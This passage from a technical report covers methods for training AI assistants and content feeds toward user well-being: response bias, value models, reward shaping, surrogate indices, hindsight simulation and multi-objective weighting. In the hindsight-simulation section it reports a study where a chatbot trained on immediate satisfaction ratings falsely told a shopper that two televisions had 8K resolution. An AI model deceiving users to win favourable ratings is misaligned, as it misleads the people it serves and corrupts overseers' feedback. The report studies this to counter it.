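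The bias matters most for training when it differs between the things the system can choose. If the survey overstated satisfaction equally for every video, the ranking of videos wouldn't change. But suppose two types of video each satisfy half their viewers. Viewers who dislike the first type close the app, so only 1% of them answer the survey, compared with 4% of everyone else. The first type will appear to satisfy 80% of viewers and the second 50%, and a system trained on the answers will favour the videos that drive unhappy viewers away.

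Longer studies have the same problem, because participants drop out. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations, and that those willing to take part may not be typical.

### Predicting the outcome from a partial record

A value model predicts how an unfinished conversation will turn out. To train one, developers collect finished conversations whose users later reported an outcome, such as whether they regretted a decision. They cut each conversation off at several points and train the model to predict the outcome from everything before the cut. Each reply then gets some of the credit or blame, depending on whether the prediction rises or falls after it.

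The table shows an invented conversation with a user who is thinking of leaving their job. Four weeks later the user reports no regret, which the developers count as an outcome of 1 (regret would be 0).

| Point in the conversation | Predicted chance of no regret | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| The user describes the plan | 0.50 | |
| The assistant asks about savings | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| The assistant calls the plan brilliant | 0.45 | −0.15 |
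| The assistant suggests talking to a former colleague | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| The user answers the follow-up survey | Set to 0, as nothing remains to predict | 1 − 0.55 = +0.45 |

The main weakness is that the prediction can change for reasons unrelated to the reply. If the user mentions a supportive family in their next message, the prediction may rise and the assistant's previous reply will be credited for it. Over many conversations, these errors should average out if the model's predictions are accurate. To make them accurate, developers still need outcome reports from many users, and those reports are subject to the response bias described above.

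### Why shaping speeds learning but adds no goal

The rewards in the table combine the real outcome with the bonus used in potential-based shaping:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ(s) is the value model's prediction in situation s, and the discount factor γ equals 1. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced this form of bonus. The intermediate predictions cancel out and the developers set the final one to zero, so the bonuses add up to minus the starting prediction. In the example, the four rewards add up to 0.50, which is the real outcome (1) minus the starting prediction (0.50). A conversation from the same starting point that ended in regret would total −0.50. The two totals differ by 1, as they would without shaping.

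*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the paper, gives the general proof. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward a system can expect if it takes action a in situation s and makes the best choices afterwards. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action available in that situation, the best action stays the same.

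Shaping can make learning faster because some of the feedback arrives immediately. If Φ were a perfect estimate of the reward still to come under the best policy, the best action would have an average shaped reward of zero and every worse action would have a negative one, so the system would have to look only one step ahead. Designers can't know the perfect Φ, but a rough estimate can help, such as a robot's distance to its goal on a grid. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping that uses Φ as its initial estimates. How much shaping helps in large systems is less clear, since *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most reports of faster learning come from grid worlds and other simple settings.

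For the same reason, shaping alone can't add a well-being goal. Suppose the developers of the job-advice assistant stop running the follow-up survey but keep the bonuses. The total for the conversation is now −0.50 whatever the assistant says, so training doesn't favor any reply over another. If they also drop the last subtraction, the total rises with the final prediction. This adds a new goal, but it is a high prediction rather than a user without regrets.

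*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best, unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task. Klassen gives the example of a simulated bicycle that researchers rewarded for moving towards a goal but didn't penalise for moving away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. A chatbot that received a bonus whenever a user's mood improved, with no deduction when it worsened, could do something similar by alternately worrying and reassuring the user. Potential-based shaping would deduct as much for the worry as it added for the reassurance.

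### The surrogate index

Economists also need to estimate late effects from early evidence, usually to judge a policy before its long-term results are in. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measures into a surrogate index, which is the expected late outcome given a person's early measures and background characteristics. They use an experiment to estimate how a change affects the early measures, and an older data set to estimate how those measures relate to the late outcome.

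Suppose a company wants to know how a new version of its assistant will affect WHO-5 scores in a year's time. After a month, users who received the new version at random are sleeping 0.1 hours longer and rate their regret about time spent 0.5 points lower than other users do. In the older data, each extra hour of sleep goes with a WHO-5 score 4 points higher, and each point less of regret with a score 2 points higher. The estimated effect is 0.1 × 4 + 0.5 × 2, or 1.4 points. (These numbers are invented too.)

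The method relies on the surrogacy assumption, which means that once you know someone's early measures and background, knowing which version they used doesn't help predict their late outcome. This would be false if the new version also led people to see their friends less, and the resulting loneliness lowered their later scores without affecting sleep or regret in the first month. The company couldn't discover this from its data, because neither data set contains both the version and the late outcome. Athey and colleagues also assume that the early measures predict the late outcome equally well in both data sets, and that chance or recorded characteristics explain who received the change. They note that these assumptions are closely related to the missing-at-random assumption for surveys.

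Using more early measures makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. Clicks may predict purchases well when the adverts are informative, but clickbait adverts attract clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website would probably reduce the error.

Adding more measures doesn't remove the problem of hidden common causes, though. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that surrogacy can fail even when the early measures capture every route from the change to the late outcome. For instance, people with a lot of free time may use an app heavily this week and still be using it next year. A change that increases this week's use doesn't give anyone more free time, so the index will overestimate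 its effect. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, the early measure improves while the late outcome gets worse. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a way to account for hidden common causes, but it isn't yet clear how well it would work for well-being.

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn how early outcomes relate to later ones. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and benefits were enough to closely estimate the programme's actual effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. This is encouraging, but early employment predicts later employment unusually well, and a month of good sleep may be less predictive of how someone's life will go.

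The evidence from technology companies is mixed. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts, who agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually point in the same direction. At Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. The experts also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the same outcome. But when the search engine Bing deliberately made its results worse, users at first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually came back less often. And in a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, several methods that relied on observational data gave biased estimates, some in the wrong direction.

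Almost all of this evidence concerns business outcomes such as revenue and return visits. Well-being is probably harder, because a company records every visit automatically but has to ask people how they are. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company must run at least some long experiments to validate a surrogate. They also warn that estimates from a surrogate can look more precise than they are, since the usual margin of error doesn't account for hidden common causes.

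A surrogate index can serve as a training target as well as an evaluation tool. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to learn a policy for raising revenue over 18 months. A policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not do detectably better than existing practice. The index-based policy performed similarly to one trained on actual 18-month revenue, but Sigerson and colleagues note that this comparison had little statistical power.

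### Comparing whole conversations by how they turned out

The most expensive of the four methods is to follow up with users days or weeks after a conversation, or after months of use. Developers pair records that started from similar situations, prefer the one in each pair that led to less regret or greater clarity, and train the system to make similar sequences of replies more likely. They don't have to work out which reply made the difference, because the preference applies to the whole sequence.

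The main weakness is that this method requires many follow-up answers. A developer who wanted 10,000 pairs without using any conversation twice would need 20,000 answers, which means contacting 800,000 users at the 2.5% response rate from the earlier example. It would also have to repeat some of this work after changing the assistant, because the old conversations would no longer represent how it behaves. And some conversations turn out better only because the user had an easier problem, so the developer has to match users carefully or assign them to different versions at random.

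Follow-ups also reduce users' privacy, because the developer must keep a record of a personal conversation and link it to later questions about the user's life. Anderson and colleagues respond that follow-ups should be voluntary and collect as little data as possible. They would use follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only after someone has validated them.

### Simulating the later judgment

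A developer can avoid the wait by simulating the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The paper argues that a rater who judges a conversation as soon as it ends has to guess how things will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess by making the user too optimistic. If the rater first sees a simulated outcome, the assistant gains much less from raising false hopes. The simulation may be wrong, but its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the user.

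Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, decided what to buy and compared pairs of conversations. It compared them right after the decision for ordinary RLHF, but for the hindsight version it first received some information about the outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's needs. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

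The researchers scored each purchase for its real value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price at which the customer could have bought one, divided by the price they paid. As ordinary training went on, satisfaction ratings rose while real value fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained this way told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution they wanted, when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the options had it.

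Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements, and buyers could then return it.

| Measure | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
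| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have no reason to prefer the better chatbot. This is good evidence that the timing of a judgment can change what a system learns. It is weaker evidence about well-being, because the researchers assigned participants their requirements, and the later judgment came in the same session and was about a single purchase.

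The simulated task was also easy, since a table of product features showed whether a television had 8K resolution. No such table exists for how someone will feel six weeks after following advice to leave a partner. Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulated users become less realistic over long periods, may reproduce stereotypes, and can't reveal risks that were absent from the simulator's training data. Liang and colleagues also expect that situations with many stages will need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

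## Combining well-being with the main goal and setting its weight

A system with two goals has two scores for each option, and it needs a rule for choosing when the scores rank the options differently. Suppose a company is choosing among three policies for an assistant and scores each from 0 to 10 on completed tasks, the primary objective, and on well-being. Policy A scores (10, 0), policy B scores (4, 4) and policy C scores (0, 10). These numbers and all later ones about the three policies are invented.

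No policy here beats another on both goals, so all three lie on the Pareto front, the set of options where improving one goal means worsening another. Engineers have several methods for choosing from a front, and these don't all lead to the same policy.

### Weighted sums

The simplest method multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

U = (1 − α)P + αW

Suppose a system selects the policy with the highest combined score, (1 − α)P + αW, where P is the primary score, W is the well-being score, and α is the weight on well-being, between 0 and 1. Policy A has P = 10 and W = 0, policy B has 4 on both, and policy C has P = 0 and W = 10. Their combined scores are 10(1 − α), 4, and 10α. Either α or 1 − α must be at least 0.5, so A or C always scores 5 or more. No weight ever selects B, although it is the only policy that achieves anything on both goals.

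Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain this geometrically in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. On a chart of the two scores, maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line outwards until it touches the last available point. The line joining A and C passes through (5, 5). B lies behind it, in a dent, so the last point the sliding line touches is always A or C, whatever the weights. Mathematicians call a front with such a dent non-convex. If B scored (6, 6), equal weights would select it.

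Some systems don't have this problem. A feed makes millions of small decisions and can change them one at a time as the weight on well-being rises, which gives many intermediate results. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) shows that weighted sums find the whole front for a broad class of systems that accept or reject individual cases. Language models are less predictable. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) tested a range of fixed weights on a language-model training task, and the results moved around the front irregularly.

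A weighted sum also gives every point of well-being the same value relative to the primary objective, so raising someone's well-being from 0 to 1 counts as much as raising it from 9 to 10. It suits cases where differences in well-being are small, the builders can say how much of the primary objective they would trade for a point of well-being, and no outcome is so bad that they would reject it whatever they gained in return.

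### A floor under well-being

If there is a level of well-being that the builders refuse to go below, they can write it as a constraint:

maximise P, subject to W ≥ d

Here d is the floor. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) traces this approach, the ε-constraint method, to a 1971 paper and presents it as one way around the dent problem. If the floor is 3 and everyone gets the same policy, the rule excludes A. B scores 4 on the primary objective and C scores 0, so the company releases B.

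The method assumes that someone can justify the number 3. It rules out options that fall even slightly below the floor and gives no credit for exceeding it. Raising the floor from 4 to 4.1 would switch the choice from B to C and cut the primary score from 4 to 0. A floor makes most sense when an established threshold exists, such as the WHO-5 cut-off of 50.

### Strict priority with thresholds

Builders can instead rank the goals. The system compares policies on well-being first, but only up to a threshold t, and uses the primary objective to break ties:

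compare min(W, t) first, then P

With a threshold of 3, A gets 0 while B and C both get 3. B wins the tie because it has the higher primary score. The floor also selected B, and the two methods differ only when no policy reaches the threshold. If C were unavailable and the threshold were 5, a floor would reject both A and B, while strict priority would select B because it comes closest.

Without the threshold, a feed would trade any amount of relevance for the slightest gain in predicted well-being, which may well be a prediction error. The method is appropriate when one goal is a precondition for the other. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related training method, GDPO, in which some rewards count only once a prerequisite score has passed a minimum. Developers of tutoring software could use this to reward speed only after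 pupils' reported stress had fallen below a limit.

### The smallest largest shortfall

The Chebyshev rule starts from an ideal point, usually the best score available on each goal. It measures how far each policy falls short of the ideal on each goal and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

minimise max[w₁(z₁ − P), w₂(z₂ − W)]

If the ideal point (z₁, z₂) is (10, 10) and both weights are 0.5, A falls short by 0 on the primary objective and by 10 on well-being, so its largest weighted shortfall is 5. C's is also 5. B falls short by 6 on both objectives, so its largest weighted shortfall is 3. The rule picks B because its shortfall is the smallest.

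*Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026), a paper on materials design, treats this rule and the weighted sum as two ends of one family. The general form raises each weighted shortfall to a power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. At p = 1 this is the plain sum, so A and C get 5 each, B gets 6, and B loses as before. At p = 2, A and C still get 5, but B gets about 4.2 and wins. As p grows, the largest shortfall counts for more, and in the limit it is the only one that counts.

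Every option on the front has some set of Chebyshev weights that will select it, but *GaussianPSL* (2025) notes that nobody knows those weights in advance. The rule also depends on the ideal point. If the builders had set it at (20, 10), the largest weighted shortfall would be 5 for A and 8 for B, so the rule would pick A. In reinforcement learning, the best achievable scores are usually unknown, so *GraphAllocBench* (2026) uses a moving estimate of the ideal point. In its experiments, a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule was the most robust on fronts with deep dents. The rule suits builders who want balance and have a believable ideal for each goal.

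### Showing people the front

Builders can also compute the Pareto front and let people choose from it. Builders then don't need to fix a weight beforehand, so this method suits cases where the people affected disagree about the trade-off or can't judge it until they see real options. It assumes the people choosing can understand what the scores mean.

Training a separate language model for each set of weights can be expensive, because N sets require N training runs, as *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out. One alternative is to train a single model that takes the weights as an input. *One Model for All* (2026) does this so that users can choose their own trade-off, and criticises ordinary RLHF for committing everyone to one average preference that the developer chose.

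The next table shows what each method selects. In the last column, the company can give different policies to different users and judges the result by its averages.

| Method | One policy for everyone | Mixtures allowed, judged on averages |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | A or C (a tie) | Any mixture of A and C (a tie) |
| Floor of 3 | B | 70% A, 30% C |
| Priority to well-being up to 3 | B | 70% A, 30% C |
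| Chebyshev, ideal (10, 10), equal weights | B | 50% A, 50% C |
| Pareto front | A, B and C | All mixtures of A and C, without B |

### Floors on averages and floors for each person

B disappears from the last column because mixtures of A and C have better averages. If 70% of users get A and 30% get C, the averages are (7, 3). This mixture meets the floor of 3 and completes far more tasks than B, but it gives 70% of users a well-being score of 0 and the other 30% a score of 10, whereas B gives everyone a 4.

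A company therefore has to decide whether the floor of 3 applies to the average of W or to each person's W. A floor on the average allows the mixture, while a floor for each person requires B.

Researchers in multi-objective learning draw a similar distinction between scoring the average outcome and averaging the scores of individual outcomes. Suppose the company multiplies the two scores, so that failing completely on either goal gives zero. Applied to the averages, this gives the mixture 7 × 3 = 21 and B 4 × 4 = 16. Applied to each person, it gives everyone in the mixture zero, since 10 × 0 and 0 × 10 are both zero, while everyone under B still gets 16. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has a similar example, in which the policy with the better averages scores zero in every run. According to *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement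 Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024), medical treatments should be chosen by scoring individual outcomes, because each patient cares about their own cure and side effects, not the average patient's.

The period over which scores are averaged also matters. If the same person got A on 70% of days and C on 30%, their average would be 3, and a good weekend might really make up for some dull weekdays. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) adds the option of scoring each moment separately, and recommends it when a combination of outcomes is dangerous at the moment it happens. For example, a delivery robot that nearly hits a pedestrian can't make up for it by being quiet for the rest of the week.

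Training methods for language models often use floors on averages because they are easier to optimise. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked raters to judge helpfulness and harm separately and trained a model for each. They then maximised helpfulness under a limit on harm. They first wrote the limit to cover every reply, but this is difficult to guarantee, so they limited average harm instead and added an adjustable margin. Human evaluators found the model more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of training than the starting model.

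Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that a model can meet a limit on its average harm score while still giving unsafe replies. If scores above 0 are unsafe, a reply scoring −10 and another scoring 5 average −2.5, which meets the limit even though the second reply is unsafe. They also trained a model that met the limit while nearly half its replies were unsafe. Further training against the average limit made it no safer, because it already met that limit. They instead penalise only the harmful part of each reply, max(C, 0), where C is its harm score, so that very safe replies can't offset unsafe ones. With this change, the number of unsafe replies fell.

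The same penalty works for well-being. The company can subtract λ times the average of each person's shortfall below 3. A then scores 10 − 3λ, B scores 4 and C scores 0. Once λ exceeds 2, B scores higher than A, C and every mixture of the three. A weighted sum can therefore select B, provided the company converts each person's well-being into a shortfall before adding across people.

A floor for each person is hard to apply literally. The company can't measure everyone's well-being, and some people will be below any floor because of bereavement or illness. It could instead set the floor on the change in each person's well-being, or limit the share of people who fall below it. Girgis and colleagues use the second kind of limit, expressed as rates of unwanted behaviour. If the company allowed at most 10% of users to fall below 3, its best choice would be A for 10% and B for 90%, with averages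 of (4.6, 3.6).

### The Lagrange multiplier as a price

A training procedure can't directly obey an instruction such as "keep average well-being at 3 or more", because it only follows a reward. The Lagrange multiplier λ converts the floor into a reward by charging for every point below it and paying for every point above it:

L = P + λ(W − 3)

Let p be the share of users who get A, with the rest getting C. Average P is then 10p and average W is 10(1 − p), so

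L = 10p + λ[10(1 − p) − 3] = 10p(1 − λ) + 7λ

If λ is below 1, L is highest when everyone gets A, and average well-being is 0. If λ is above 1, L is highest when everyone gets C, and the company gives up more tasks than the floor requires. All mixtures are equally good only at λ = 1, so the multiplier for this floor is 1. The company can then choose the mixture that just meets the floor, which is 70:30 (p = 0.7).

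The multiplier also measures how much of the primary objective is lost for each extra point of well-being. Raising the floor from 3 to 4 would require p = 0.6 and lower the primary score from 7 to 6, so one more point of well-being means one less point of completed tasks. If the policies already exceeded the floor without the constraint, the multiplier would be 0. A manager who sees the multiplier rise to 8 knows that the floor now sacrifices far more completed tasks per point of well-being and can ask whether it is worth keeping.

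Fairness rules also set welfare weights implicitly. Rolf and colleagues show that requiring a lender to accept two groups at roughly equal rates has the same effect as giving positive welfare weights to the disadvantaged group and negative ones to the advantaged group. A stricter rule corresponds to a larger weight on welfare.

In practice nobody knows the right multiplier beforehand, so the procedure adjusts it during training:

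λ ← max[0, λ + η(3 − W)]

The multiplier λ rises while well-being is below the floor and falls while it is above, and the step size η controls how fast. Suppose η is 0.1, λ starts at 0, and the system switches completely to whichever policy scores best. It begins with A, where W is 0, so λ rises by 0.3 per round until it reaches 1.2. C then scores best, W jumps to 10, and λ drops to 0.5, so the system returns to A. It eventually repeats a ten-round cycle, with seven rounds of A and three of C.

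Average well-being over the cycle is exactly 3, but if training stops at any point, the company is left with either A or C. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) makes this criticism of Lagrangian training in general, because the method's guarantees hold only on average and the parameters of a large model can't sensibly be averaged. The paper proposes a fixed penalty that applies only when the average breaks the limit. In the example, any such penalty above 1 per point would make the 70:30 mixture the single best choice, which would remove the cause of the swings between A and C.

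A multiplier has the same limitation as any weighted sum. If the company must give everyone the same policy, the floor requires B, but no value of λ gives B the highest score. The company would have to compare the policies directly or penalise only shortfalls, as above.

Measurement error can also make a floor appear to hold when it doesn't. Suppose the company surveys 100 people at random and their answers average 3.1, with a standard deviation of 2. The true average could easily be below the floor of 3. To be 95% confident that it isn't, the company would need a survey average of about 3.33. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the method of Dai and colleagues has no formal guarantee of this kind and builds one into training.

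Developers can also apply a multiplier after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) calculates a single multiplier, λ, from the limit and subtracts λ times the predicted harm from the reward while the trained model writes its replies. A developer who wanted a different limit could then recalculate λ instead of retraining the model.

### Putting the goals in common units

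The meaning of a weight depends on the units of the scores it multiplies. Suppose the company uses P + 0.5W. A's total is 10 and C's is 5, so the company releases A. Then a colleague starts reporting well-being from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 10. C's well-being score becomes 100, its total becomes 50, and the company releases C. The new scale makes well-being count ten times as much in the total, even though nobody's well-being or values have changed. To keep the old trade-off, the company would have to divide the weight by ten, to 0.05.

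Even when two scores use the same scale, one can have more influence on the combined score because it varies more. For example, if an assistant writes several replies to the same question, their task scores might have a standard deviation of 2 and their predicted well-being scores a standard deviation of 0.2. With equal weights, a typical difference in task scores would then count ten times as much as a typical difference in well-being. Dividing each score by its standard deviation corrects this, so a weight of 1 makes one standard deviation of well-being worth one standard deviation of the primary objective.

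The order in which developers standardise and add the rewards for different goals matters, as Girgis and colleagues found with GRPO, a common way of training language models. GRPO generates a group of replies to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If developers add the rewards before standardising them, each goal's effective weight becomes its stated weight times its standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the total. Changing one stated weight changes the total and therefore the effective weight of every other goal. Standardising each goal's rewards before adding them removes this problem.

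They compared the two orders in a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal, avoid lava and keep its battery above 10%, with a limit of 1% on each violation. Standardising first gave more stable learning, though they acknowledge that it doesn't exactly preserve the original objective. Standardising predicted well-being also risks turning prediction errors into large rewards, because the standard deviation used as the divisor is tiny when all the replies in a group have almost the same predicted well-being.

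### Choosing the exchange rate

Common units make a weight interpretable, but someone still has to choose it. One way is to ask decision-makers for an exchange rate. Suppose they would accept 2% fewer completed tasks for a rise of 0.1 standard deviations in average well-being. A full standard deviation is then worth 20%, and the objective becomes the percentage of tasks completed plus 20 times well-being in standard deviations. The builders should test this rate on a larger change. If the same people wouldn't give up 20% of tasks for a full standard deviation, a fixed weight misrepresents what they want, and a floor or a curve would fit better.

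A measure's quality should also affect its weight. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) analyses systems that add up behaviours such as clicks, likes and shares. Users do better when the system gives more weight to behaviours that reliably show what people value and that it can predict with little error. When content producers respond to the weights, how hard each behaviour is to manipulate also matters. In a test on about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook, weights calculated for users gave higher value than weights that ignored prediction error. They also reduced misinformation, although that wasn't a target. By the same reasoning, a survey prediction that is noisy or easy to manipulate deserves less weight than the importance of well-being alone would suggest.

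Builders can then test how much the choice of weight matters by halving it, doubling it and trying the values that different stakeholders proposed. If the result stays much the same across that range, the company doesn't need to resolve the disagreement. With the three policies, however, a weighted sum selects A at α = 0.49 and C at α = 0.51, so a small disagreement about the weight leads to a very different product.

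### When the well-being score is noisy

Rolf and colleagues studied what happens to the trade-off when the scores are predictions with errors in them. Their system decides which cases to select, such as which videos to promote. Each case has a predicted profit p and a predicted welfare effect w, and the system selects it if (1 − α)p + αw is at least 0. They prove that the loss from using predictions in place of true scores is at most

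(1 − α) × (average error in p) + α × (average error in w)

If the average error is 0.1 for profit and 0.5 for welfare (invented figures), raising the weight on welfare, α, from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the limit on the loss from 0.18 to 0.42. A system may therefore lose more when it puts more weight on a badly measured goal.

Rolf and colleagues tested this on data about abalone, a shellfish. The profit score depended on meat and shell, and the welfare score rose with age because harvesting older animals is more sustainable. With only 33 training examples, raising α still produced a sensible trade-off. With 16 examples, the welfare predictions were so poor that putting any weight on them lowered actual welfare. So a company can harm the people it means to help by optimising a bad estimate of their well-being. Rolf and colleagues say that builders can detect such errors by checking predictions against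 data held out of training.

The other test used 39,817 YouTube videos. The profit score came from view counts, and the welfare score came from a model's estimate of how likely each video was to promote a debunked conspiracy theory. Compared with the policy that maximised engagement, giving up 0.1% of engagement raised average quality by 1.1%. At α = 0.8, raising quality by a further 0.3% reduced engagement by 5.2%. Each unit of quality gained therefore required about 190 times as much engagement loss at the second point as at the first. Builders who have never put any weight on well-being may be able to make the first improvements with very little loss to their main goal.

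These figures come from a calculation on existing data, not from a change to YouTube's recommendations. A video without conspiracy theories also doesn't necessarily benefit its viewers. Rolf and colleagues checked the front against 541 hand-labelled videos as well, and the predicted and actual curves had similar shapes. They consider this check optimistic because the model behind the quality score was trained on the same videos.

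### Experiments with language models

The trade-off closest to well-being appears in an experiment on chatbots for psychotherapy. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) surveyed 335 people with experience of mental health problems, and 62.7% ranked empathy as the most important quality in a therapist. The researchers then trained some models for empathy alone and others for both empathy and safety. A language model playing 50 patients compared the models' answers to 600 questions. The table shows the average share of comparisons each model won.

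| Training | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy only | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Both goals, multi-objective preference training | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Both goals, combined in one training loss | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Two separately trained models merged | 52.5% | 58.4% |

The second row has 16 points less empathy than the first and 14.8 points more safety, a loss of about 1.1 points of empathy for each point of safety gained. The third row is a worse tradeoff than the second, because it has much less empathy and about the same safety. Merging two finished models was worse on both goals than either method that trained for them together.

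When the researchers trained for four or five therapeutic qualities plus safety, the safety advantage over the untrained model shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to training pressure being spread over more goals. This is a reason to be careful about adding every component of well-being as a separate term.

In a blind comparison, clinicians preferred the model trained on all the qualities to the untrained one, though they didn't agree closely with one another, especially about overall preference. Neither clinicians' judgments nor tests with simulated patients can show whether people who used the chatbot would get better.

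Other researchers adjust the weights during training instead of fixing them in advance. Lu and colleagues observe that a model may master one goal early, and that training with fixed weights then keeps putting effort into that goal. One of their methods gives a larger reward whenever a new version of the model extends the Pareto front, which they measure by the area (or volume, with more than two goals) that the results cover. Measured from (0, 0), the rectangle under A has an area of 10 × 0 = 0, and the one under C also has an area of 0, but the one under B has an area of 16. The method would therefore reward finding B, which a fixed weighted sum never selects.

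The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly. With one training algorithm and weights that favoured accuracy, the adaptive method raised average accuracy from 78.9% to 80.5% and clarity from 97.7% to 98.8%, and shortened answers slightly. With equal weights, it shortened answers but lowered both accuracy and clarity. The gains are modest, and a computer can check these goals within seconds. A developer using well-being surveys would have to wait much longer to learn whether a new version had extended the Pareto front.

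### When both goals rise together

A system faces a trade-off only if it is already on the Pareto front. If the company's current assistant scores (3, 3), switching to B improves both completed tasks and well-being, so the company doesn't need a weight to justify the switch. Many real systems are probably below the front too, because nobody has tried to improve them on some goals. Dai and colleagues made their model both more helpful and less harmful, even though the two goals often conflict.

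Sometimes one option is best on every goal. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used two goals and a Chebyshev rule to search for better versions of the software that surrounds an AI agent. In one test, the early rounds produced two versions that each led on a different goal, but the last round produced one that was best on both. The rule's ability to find options in dents in the trade-off curve therefore didn't matter there, but it still helped the search by rejecting versions that improved one goal by sacrificing the other.

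Joint gains are also more likely when the goals are correlated. If videos that people find relevant also tend to leave them in a better mood, selecting for relevance will raise mood too. In simulations, Rolf and colleagues found that a positive correlation let an accurate profit score partly make up for a noisy welfare score. But when the welfare score was much noisier, putting too much weight on it lowered welfare, because the system made too little use of the more accurate profit score. A company may then do more for well-being by improving its survey than by raising the weight.

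### Who sets the weight

Companies have an interest in how much weight well-being gets, since the primary objective often brings in their revenue. Fiduciary law, which requires people such as trustees and doctors to act with loyalty and care towards those who depend on them, offers one standard for setting that weight. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, describe its duty of impartiality, under which a fiduciary may give beneficiaries different weights and change them as circumstances change, but not out of self-interest or favouritism. A company under this duty could give teenagers' sleep more weight than adults' sleep, but it couldn't reduce that weight in order to profit from tired teenagers watching more advertisements. Benthall and Shekman take no position on which AI systems the law should hold to fiduciary duties.

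Laukkonen and colleagues object to a system that maximises someone else's idea of a good life, but accept one that users have authorised to hold them to their own higher goals. For a personal assistant, this could mean a setting that moves the system along the Pareto front. But people want different things at different times. Someone might give well-being a high weight on Sunday morning and turn it off at midnight, when it would have helped most. Anderson and colleagues think the user should still be able to override the system, but want the system to give a reason when it pushes back.

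A personal setting can't cover effects on other people. A driver shouldn't be able to choose how much weight a navigation app gives to the sleep of residents on a quiet street, and the residents can't each have their own routing policy. Anderson and colleagues propose constraints on harm to others alongside the user's own choices. Someone has to set those limits on behalf of people who may never have opened the app, and a company that wants their agreement will have to show them the downsides of each limit and whom it would protect.

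## Content feeds: what happened when platforms added well-being and satisfaction goals

A feed has far more posts available than anyone could read, so it scores them and shows the highest-scoring ones first. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into four stages. The system removes posts that break the platform's rules, selects candidates that might interest the user, scores each candidate, and then adjusts the order, for instance so that one source doesn't fill the screen. Well-being goals usually enter at the scoring stage.

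### How a feed scores a post

A post's ranking score is typically a weighted sum of predictions about how likely the user is to like, share or comment on it. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) set out what platform staff and academics agreed on at a one-day workshop, supported by public evidence and leaked company documents. They note that the full formula often has hundreds of other terms, and that platforms have no agreed method for finding the weights that best keep users coming back.

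The platform predicts how the user would answer a survey question such as "Is this post worth your time?", gives the predicted answer its own weight, and adds it to the sum, as it does with a predicted like. The table shows two posts with invented numbers.

| | Post A, a political quarrel | Post B, a friend's photos |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 4% | 15% |
| Chance of a comment | 6% | 2% |
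| Chance of a share | 3% | 1% |
| Chance of answering "worth my time" | 30% | 60% |
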